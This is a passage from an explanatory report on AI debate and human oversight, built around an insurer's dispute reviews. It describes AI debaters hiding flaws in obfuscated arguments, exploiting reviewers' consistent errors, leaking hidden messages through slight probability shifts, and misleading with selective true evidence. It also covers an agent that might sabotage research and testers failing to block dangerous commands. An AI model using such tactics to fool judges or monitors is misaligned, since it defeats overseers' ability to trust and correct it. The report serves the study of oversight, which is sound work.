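No protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can send her to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *b* bits can choose among fewer than 2*ᵇ* places in total. If the answer depends on each of a million input bits, she must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Letting her choose at random where to look saves about three bits at most, even if she is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

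These figures don't measure how long the reviewer's work takes. Twenty of the 23 bits are an address, which software can open for her instantly, but the other three might take seconds or an hour. For a gate, she compares three bits with a four-row table. In an insurance dispute, a single bit could record whether a house counts as empty when a neighbour sleeps there twice, and she might have to read the clause, learn the facts and ask a lawyer before deciding. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the task involves no human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how many queries a judge needs when the task depends on human values.

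Debate helps the review budget if it reduces the minutes reviewers spend per correct verdict. The insurer's 90 high-stakes disputes take 12 minutes each. If debate halved that time without making reviewers less accurate, it would free 540 minutes a day, exactly enough to settle the 90 medium-stakes disputes that now go without review. Settling them would avert another 360 units of loss. If reviewers instead spent the saved minutes reading the debaters' arguments, debate would save no time and would be worth using only if it made verdicts more accurate.

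### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Cross-examination saves the judge's time by making the prover write everything down, which for a large change to a program would mean documenting why every line works. Recursive debate requires much less writing. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, the critic picks one to dispute, the prover splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a dispute about a program narrows to one function, then to a library that the function uses, and finally to which version of the library is running. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

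Recursive debate fails when the prover makes an obfuscated argument, which is one with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a prover falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. A composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 93, so the prover splits the claim into four: there is no factor from 2 to 25, none from 26 to 50, none from 51 to 75, and none from 76 to 92. The last subclaim is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97. A critic can easily find these factors, so this argument isn't obfuscated.

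If the number is hundreds of digits long, the critic may know that one of the subclaims is false but have to guess which. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't give them a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. If the critic guesses wrong, it disputes a true subclaim and loses.

Letting the critic win by asserting that there is a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because it could make the same assertion against every correct argument. The problem also occurs outside the prime number example, since obfuscated arguments arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

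### Estimating probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released in 2025, replaces the critic with an estimator that doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges only the last subclaim. In each round, the prover is rewarded for being right about the direction of the estimator's error, with a larger reward for a larger error.

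Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance, because one of the ten is certain to be false. The prover gains only if it finds an estimate that is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only 10 percentage points too low. If it supports that subclaim with another obfuscated argument of the same kind, the error in the next round is at most one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it.

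The proof shows that the estimator can keep the prover's gains small with only moderately more computing power than the prover. This holds only if the prover offers a few subclaims at a time, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound on its work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

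An estimator can defeat an honest prover's correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once, so the protocol only works well for arguments that can withstand small doubts. This requirement is called ρ-stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a sturdier argument.

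| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 66 do | about 4 |
| All of 10 conditions must hold, and they do | 10 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 50 do | 50 |

The protocol is an awkward fit for insurance because a policy often pays only if every condition on a list holds, so a single error can reverse the decision. It is better suited to scientific arguments that combine many independent studies.

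The stability requirement protects usefulness rather than safety. The estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, but the prover may also lose with one that is true. The insurer would then hold back some correct letters. A prover can avoid this by finding a more stable argument. For a program, it might supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

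The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The corrected guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any single claim can still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the estimator adapting to the prover it faces.

### Random checks and the limit on what they can save

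*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover gives its subclaims and states which are true. The critic first calculates ρ for that argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a person judges the last subclaim.

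Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of those 66 entries must be false, so a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has a more than 25% chance of finding a false one, without knowing in advance where the false entries are. For more complicated arguments, the critic calculates how often to pick each subclaim so that the chance of finding a false one is always at least 1/ρ.

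If the prover has to split its claims *d* times before a person can judge, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. The table uses ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims at each split.

| Splits | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs needed to catch it 95% of the time | Final subclaims in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
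| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |

Each run that reaches the end needs one human judgement, so checking a true claim with three splits would take 191 judgements. At a minute each, that is more than three hours of review, a tiny fraction of the time needed to review the full argument but 16 times as long as an ordinary high-stakes dispute takes. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human judgements to one, but the AI systems would then have to work through all 970,299 final subclaims. By the same arithmetic, random checks are a poor fit for a list of ten conditions. The insurer would need 29 random picks for a 95% chance of catching a single false condition, when it could check all ten instead.

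Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for answers. With three splits and ρ = 4 throughout, any method that is right 95% of the time on both true and false claims needs at least 58 answers, counting both those the critic predicts and those a person gives. Getting below 58 would require some knowledge of how human judgements relate to each other, such as a rule for inferring one answer from another.

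The new protocol has two practical advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each claim instead of an average, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, although their paper is theoretical and includes no trained debaters.

### When the person is wrong

All these protocols let a few human answers decide a large dispute, so mistakes in those answers do more damage than they would in a full review. As with training labels, consistent mistakes are worse than scattered ones, because asking more people doesn't correct them and a debater has an incentive to look for them.

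In the fire claim, suppose reviewers consistently misjudge one correct step in a thousand. If such steps are scattered at random, a correct 2,000-step calculation has an 86% chance of containing at least one. A dishonest critic that knows the reviewers' habits can name that step and win. A dishonest prover can also hide its error in a kind of step that reviewers tend to approve. Reviewers who are right on 99.9% of ordinary steps could therefore be wrong on most of the steps that debaters choose.

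One remedy is to require arguments that hold up even when some human answers are wrong. The protocol lets the critic overrule the human answer on a small share ε of questions, such as 1%. The critic must choose these questions in advance, and the prover wins only if its argument holds up with those answers overruled. If people are wrong on no more than 1% of questions, an argument that holds up under every possible choice by the critic also holds up under people's actual errors.

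Nobody could list every question the critic might overrule, so the protocol uses a frozen copy of the critic that answers yes or no, separately for each question, on whether to overrule it. The judge tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

It is unclear what the 1% should be a share of. If the vacancy clause causes 40 disputes among the insurer's 10,000 daily outputs, those disputes affect only 0.4% of outputs. A critic with a 1% allowance could then overrule every human answer about that clause, and no honest prover could win a dispute over it. If the insurer instead measures the share among the questions debaters bring to reviewers, the limit is more meaningful, but people's error rate on those questions may be far above 1%. Estimating that rate would take another pilot with specialists, like the one for low-confidence letters. The formal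 argument also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats a different kind of error, in which a person chooses a sound check but carries it out wrongly. Its model has one AI system defending a claim and no opposing debater. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly executed check, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person executes the check properly. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most:

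1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by this probability, and a failed check rejects the claim. If she accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1/20, or 5%, however the AI system adapts its answers. Extra checks also make her more likely to reject a true claim, since each one is another chance for her to make a mistake. The table shows both effects when the AI system always answers adequately.

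| False claims that a proper check catches | Checks executed properly | Passes needed | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |

The last column is a guaranteed minimum. The real figure could be higher because a true claim may pass even when the reviewer makes a mistake. Still, a reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly can't be sure of meeting a 5% limit on both kinds of error, even with checks that catch half of all false claims. Making each check easier would help more than adding checks. In one of the paper's examples, five small random checks on a matrix calculation meet both limits, while redoing the whole calculation with the same effort doesn't.

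That example uses assumed figures for how hard each check is, and no people took part in the study. The value of *c* must also hold for every answer the AI system might give, including answers written to confuse the reviewer. She can still follow up on anything that looks suspicious, provided a fixed share of her checks remain random. Only the random checks have a known chance of catching a false claim, so she needs more passes in total.

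### Winning with accurate but selective evidence

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the reviewer about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe is right, but chooses evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected, a question the judge isn't supposed to decide.

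The same thing could happen in the fire claim. Suppose the calculation contains two errors, one in the age of a fridge and the other in the value of a necklace with an odd-looking receipt. The critic can win by naming either. If it always chooses errors like the one about the necklace, the reviewer may come to suspect the family of fraud, even though every statement she read was true and she had a good reason to reject the letter.

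Holland and colleagues study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human answers. Their prover shifts each probability it reports slightly in one direction to signal a hidden message. At *K* = 1, shifts below 1/2,400 change the prover's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information leaked grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. By that formula, a shift of 1/2,400 would take about six million steps to reveal much, so a debate over 2,000 steps would leak almost nothing this way. Choosing which true evidence to present is probably the greater danger. The theorems don't measure how much a person's beliefs would change.

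As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic object to a consistent lean over many steps, even if no single figure is far enough off to lose the debate. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a lean about a tenth the size of what one step can reveal. The judge then has to check the whole set, which takes up some of the human time debate was meant to save. The remedy also doesn't address a critic that always picks the necklace.

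### What a safety case requires of people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, published a sketch of a safety case based on debate for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. Its argument is that debate training would make the agent mostly honest, that continued training would keep it honest while in use, and that the company could tolerate occasional errors. Holland and colleagues note that the link between success in debate and honesty depends on further assumptions about training and deployment.

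Human input is still needed after the agent goes into use, because continued training needs new judgements. People can make scattered mistakes but must largely avoid systematic ones, and this requirement is a recognised weak point of the sketch.

An ordinary accuracy figure can't show that people meet this requirement. The insurer's reviewers are right on 90% of today's disputes, but trained debaters would steer them towards the questions they tend to get wrong. To measure its reviewers' accuracy in debates, the insurer would have to collect the questions its own trained debaters put to them and have specialists independently answer a random sample. It would also have to repeat the test after each round of training, because the debaters may have learned to ask different questions.

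## How accurate judges are after a debate

The proofs assume that the honest debater finds the flaw and that the judge decides the last question correctly. Experiments test both assumptions together by measuring how often judges choose the right answer after a debate.

The usual experiment uses questions with known answers that are too hard for the judge alone. The debaters have an advantage, such as access to a text the judge can't see, knowledge of the subject or, when the judge is a model, greater general ability. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. For comparison, judges also answer after a consultancy or with no help. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI system sits between a non-expert who judges and an expert whose answers serve as the standard.

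### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human judges and, in their main experiment, human debaters. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or took a small point penalty to continue.

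In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human speakers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and revealed 61% as much of the story. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilful speakers should miss fewer important arguments and quotations in debates but hide evidence better in consultancies, so debate's advantage should grow as AI systems get better at arguing. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

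Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests with AI debaters and both human and model judges. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, human judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, but the model judge in that comparison was too easy to fool, believing the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a better-calibrated judge and also trained a model to debate. In their experiments, debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

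### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate has an advantage when the judge can't read the story herself, because the debaters show her parts of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that this advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. Part of the gain in the hidden-story experiments therefore probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her evaluate it.

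Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, tested weaker model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. When there was no hidden text, it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, because it couldn't follow their arguments, or when it was the same model, because their arguments gave it little new information.

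*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) based its debates on Kenton and colleagues' design and also found that judges performed better as their general ability rose. By contrast, making the model under oversight more capable barely changed its debating score. All the judges were models, so these results don't show how much training or experience would improve human judges.

### Recent experiments with human judges

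People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 experiment that did not use a hidden text. Online recruits read about unfamiliar topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and chose between a true and a false statement. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. A separate group exchanged messages with a single consultant.

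Accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower and finished 9 points higher, so the final gap understates debate's advantage. With only 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, though, a final gap of 9 points could easily be chance. The changes of mind are stronger evidence:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
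| Started right and switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy changed judges' answers from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, as one would expect when the consultant argues for the false statement in half of the sessions. Debate corrected slightly fewer wrong answers, but judges kept far more of their right ones. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy and switched at these rates, the debate group would have finished at about 62% and the consultancy group at about 49%.

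Consultancy also raised people's average confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate, while debate raised it by 10 points. People who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Accuracy was 61.3% among everyone who had read a debate, including those who would later discuss it in groups, and 75.0% among the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident. The insurer could therefore send a reviewer's hesitant verdicts to a colleague. Combining votes may also help. When the experimenters grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

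Debate had mixed effects on model judges given the same material. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Training had probably already given the stronger models most of the facts, so they had less to gain than people did. A cheap model may not be an adequate substitute for an insurer's reviewers when the insurer tests a debate format.

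Few other recent experiments have used human judges. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that the human gains were smaller in that study than in its own, although its own participants started from a lower accuracy.

The baseline raises a more serious doubt. In experiments, the consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas the insurer's drafting model is usually right and argues for what it wrote. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend, which is much closer to ordinary use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people given extra assistance did no better overall than people who consulted a model this way. According to the paper, no oversight protocol was known to have beaten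 open consultancy in a published test with human judges and a modern frontier model. The October 2026 experiment doesn't fill this gap, because its consultant argued for an assigned statement.

### A critic that may agree

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used open consultancy as the baseline, with models as judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In the debate condition, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

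The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts everything scores badly on this measure even if most solutions are correct. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
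|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's speech. Because the same two pairs lacked both conditions, the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The Qwen gain also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

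In one example, a program had to build a tree of *n* points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge worked out the correct minimum, tried three points and a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

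The other program failed only when its input was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge confidently dismissed the objection after drawing up a table of tests that nobody had run. In the table, the program handled 0 as a special case, but the code contained no such case.

When debate helped, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. This result may not hold for training or for weaker judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, giving the first debater another turn helped more when the judge was weaker. With that extra turn, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it.

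### Asking models to find the point in dispute

Debate gives each side a reason to defend its answer even after it has lost the argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the models switch answers instead. After reading each other's arguments, both models identify the crux, the premise or step that explains why their answers differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

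The test used 620 difficult questions on which two capable models had disagreed and exactly one was right, much like the insurer's disputes. The judges were small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger consultant | 64.6% |

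Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. As the last row shows, however, the judge would have done slightly better on average by ignoring the discussion and following the stronger consultant, the model that was usually right. The method beat the stronger consultant by 2.7 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but fell 7.9 points short with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a further test with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher with the method than with debate, but stronger judges scored slightly lower.

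The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little influence on these results because the consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of questions and it accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. If the insurer's 570 disputes went the same way, about 547 would end in agreement, and roughly 207 of those agreements would be wrong. Closing every case in which the models agreed would therefore add errors that no reviewer would see, almost as many as the 215 shared errors the pipeline already produces. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, so the method offers no protection against a deceptive model.

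A safer use would be to ask the models to identify the crux of their disagreement and send the reviewer both original answers, even if one model has changed its answer. The reviewer could start with the clause on which the models differed. We don't know whether this would save time, because the experiment had no human judges.

### How a few fact checks can make a judge worse

A small experiment in 2026 found that judges who could check some of the debaters' facts did worse than judges who could check none.

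The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, then 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, debated each question three times. Both could read the description of the world, but the judge could not. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B one. Before deciding, the judge could ask a fact-checking model whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

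| Checks allowed | Debates | Dishonest side beat the 70B judge | Dishonest side beat the 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 318 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 318 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 318 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 39 | 0.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the 70B judge made 30 mistakes instead of 6. The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two causes.

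About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes began when the fact-checker returned a bad result on a claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", and the judge stopped trusting the honest debater.

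The smaller judge usually failed differently. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then found that debater more trustworthy. A reviewer could make the same mistake in the burst pipe case after confirming that the side arguing for payment gave the correct policy renewal date. That date has no bearing on whether the house stood empty for more than thirty days.

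The experiment is a warning, but it doesn't measure how human judges would do. One researcher ran it with fairly small, older models, and every judge was a model. A better fact-checker might remove the first cause entirely. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the true failure rate were still 5.3%, as it was with five checks, the chance of seeing no failures in that many debates would be about 12%. The 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% with one check could also be chance.

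The 98% accuracy with no checks is suspicious because the judge knew nothing about the fictional world. The dishonest debaters may have been poor at defending false answers. More skilful debaters would probably choose their true but irrelevant facts more carefully, which could make limited checking more dangerous.

### Judge accuracy and the reward for honesty

All these experiments except Elasky and colleagues' mainly report judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols, because it depends on how often the AI system happens to be honest. Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

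agent score difference = ln(*p*ₜ) − ln(*p*ᶠ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI system argues for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability she assigns to the false answer when the system argues for that instead. If she assigns 80% in the first case and 60% in the second, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A difference of zero means the system is equally persuasive whether it argues for the true answer or the false one.

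The next table uses invented judges to show how the two measures can diverge. In it, each judge picks an answer with the probability she assigns to it.

| Judge | Accuracy if the AI is wrong half the time | Accuracy if the AI is wrong 5% of the time | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes any adviser | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| Believes a right adviser 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% | 65% | 87.5% | 0.41 |
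| Picks the right side in 85% of debates | 85% | 85% | 1.73 |

If the consultant is wrong only 5% of the time, a judge who trusts it blindly gets the best accuracy while contributing nothing. Making the consultant lie half the time avoids rewarding blind trust, but it also makes consultancy look worse than it would in normal use. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, accuracy in the experiment and in normal use are the same, because one side always argues for the truth.

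Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator available only to the stronger models. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than both letting the judge answer alone and showing it a single argument it couldn't question. Sudhir's team suspects that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate. People in the October 2026 human experiment also exchanged messages with the consultant but only read the debates, so some of debate's advantage there may have come from the lack of conversation.

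For the insurer's daily disputes, the right measures are accuracy on the real mix of cases and the minutes each verdict takes. If the insurer uses the verdicts to train its drafting model, it also needs the agent score difference, because training can change how often the model argues for something false. It can estimate the difference by having a model defend the right answer to some old cases and the wrong answer to others, then showing each reviewer only one version of a case. This works only if the model can argue convincingly for wrong answers when asked.

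### When to put a debate before the human tiebreak

A debate is most promising when the dispute depends on a long document that the reviewer has no time to read but can check in places, such as a household policy with a photograph album of receipts. It is less promising for a two-line letter, because the reviewer can already see everything a debater could show her. A debate also will not settle an ambiguous clause, because it will supply good arguments for both readings.

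Reading time limits where a full debate is worthwhile. The sessions in the hidden-story experiment averaged about 1,000 words, which take roughly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The last minute of review is worth 0.67 units of loss, so four extra minutes are worth about 2.7 units. On a high-stakes dispute, where a mistake causes a loss of 100 units, the debate is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points. On a medium-stakes dispute, the required gain is 27 points, which is impossible for reviewers who are already right 90% of the time. A single 100-word critique takes about 25 seconds to read, so it needs to add only about 3 points on a medium-stakes dispute. Either format needs a smaller gain if it replaces some of the reviewer's other reading.

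Before using debate, the insurer can run the check that Elasky and colleagues recommend. It would take a sample of disputes whose answers specialists have established and compare the critic's accuracy with that of reviewers working alone. A critic that is no more accurate than the reviewers is unlikely to help them. The insurer should then watch some reviews to see whether people open the cited passages or just paraphrase the critic.

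A 2.7-point gain in accuracy would be hard to confirm. If the insurer ran debates on a random half of its high-stakes disputes, it would need about 3,400 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That would take more than five weeks, and specialists would also have to decide every case. A large saving in review time would show up within days, so an early pilot should look for one and rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

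The reviewer needs to be able to do four things with what the debaters give her:

- Open each quotation in the original document. Software can confirm that the words are genuine, so she only has to judge what they mean in context.
- Ask whether the verdict would change if the fact were false, and skip the check if it wouldn't.
- Record "the document doesn't say" separately from "the document says otherwise".
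- Reject both answers.

The reviewer should usually start with one critique, but a critique can be persuasive and wrong. In the hidden-story debates, a third of the judges' mistakes came when they ended the debate after a single round or right after changing their preferred answer, before anyone could respond to their final reasoning. If a critique changes her mind about a high-stakes letter, the other side should get one reply before she decides.

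## Keeping human reviewers accurate

The insurer's plan assumes that its reviewers decide 90% of disputes correctly all day. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people who approve one request after another can do far worse. Anthropic's coding agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command, and the company wanted to know whether an automated classifier could safely replace those requests.

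A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers were a poor backup for the classifier, blocking only six of the commands it missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. They also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

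There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to the insurer. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it made that product the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and each saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The announcement doesn't say how often testers or the classifier blocked safe commands, and a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that artificial tasks are a common weakness in this field.

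The 17% is still striking, because most testers missed the command before they had much time to tire. In ordinary use of the same tool, people reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Part of that gap is expected, since most commands are safe and plans are open to changes. But the gap also shows that users don't approve everything by reflex, and that they push back more when a decision is large enough to have an opinion about.

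### Fatigue and rare errors

The best field evidence on approval fatigue comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

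Habituation probably explains some of the change, although 28% of the reviewers became less approving. Another possible explanation is that the agents' code improved. Two findings count against this. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and had little relation to the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, and the drop in comments is consistent with both explanations, because better code needs fewer comments.

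Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, lists the decline in scrutiny over a session only as a hypothesis for others to test. Some users stop reviewing altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files involved people who had let the agent act without asking. An insurance reviewer who can't turn off her queue can still skip most of the review by approving a letter after ten seconds.

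Fatigue can't explain the errors that testers made early on. Testers may have made them because people tend to miss things that rarely appear, and after a run of harmless commands a tester had little reason to expect a dangerous one. The results of Anthropic's experiment fit this explanation but don't test it, because no group of testers saw dangerous commands more often than the others.

If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, the insurer's reviewers are at much greater risk of missing them in audits than in disputes. About half of the disputed letters are wrong, so anyone who reads disputes has a reason to stay alert. Where the verifiers agree, only one output in 44 is wrong, so the team's 30 daily audits of these outputs turn up about two errors every three days. A reviewer who did all her audits in one sitting would usually find no errors. The insurer should mix audits in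 with the disputes and hide the verifiers' verdicts at first, so that reviewers can't tell whether they are reading an audit or a dispute.

### What to show the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to give too little attention to evidence against it. It depends partly on how much of the machine's answer a person sees. Jain and colleagues tested this with the fact-checking task described earlier. They gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth group worked without help. The table shows the results for seven of the nine on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. Unassisted raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong.

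| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| The AI's verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | Better (84%) | Worse |
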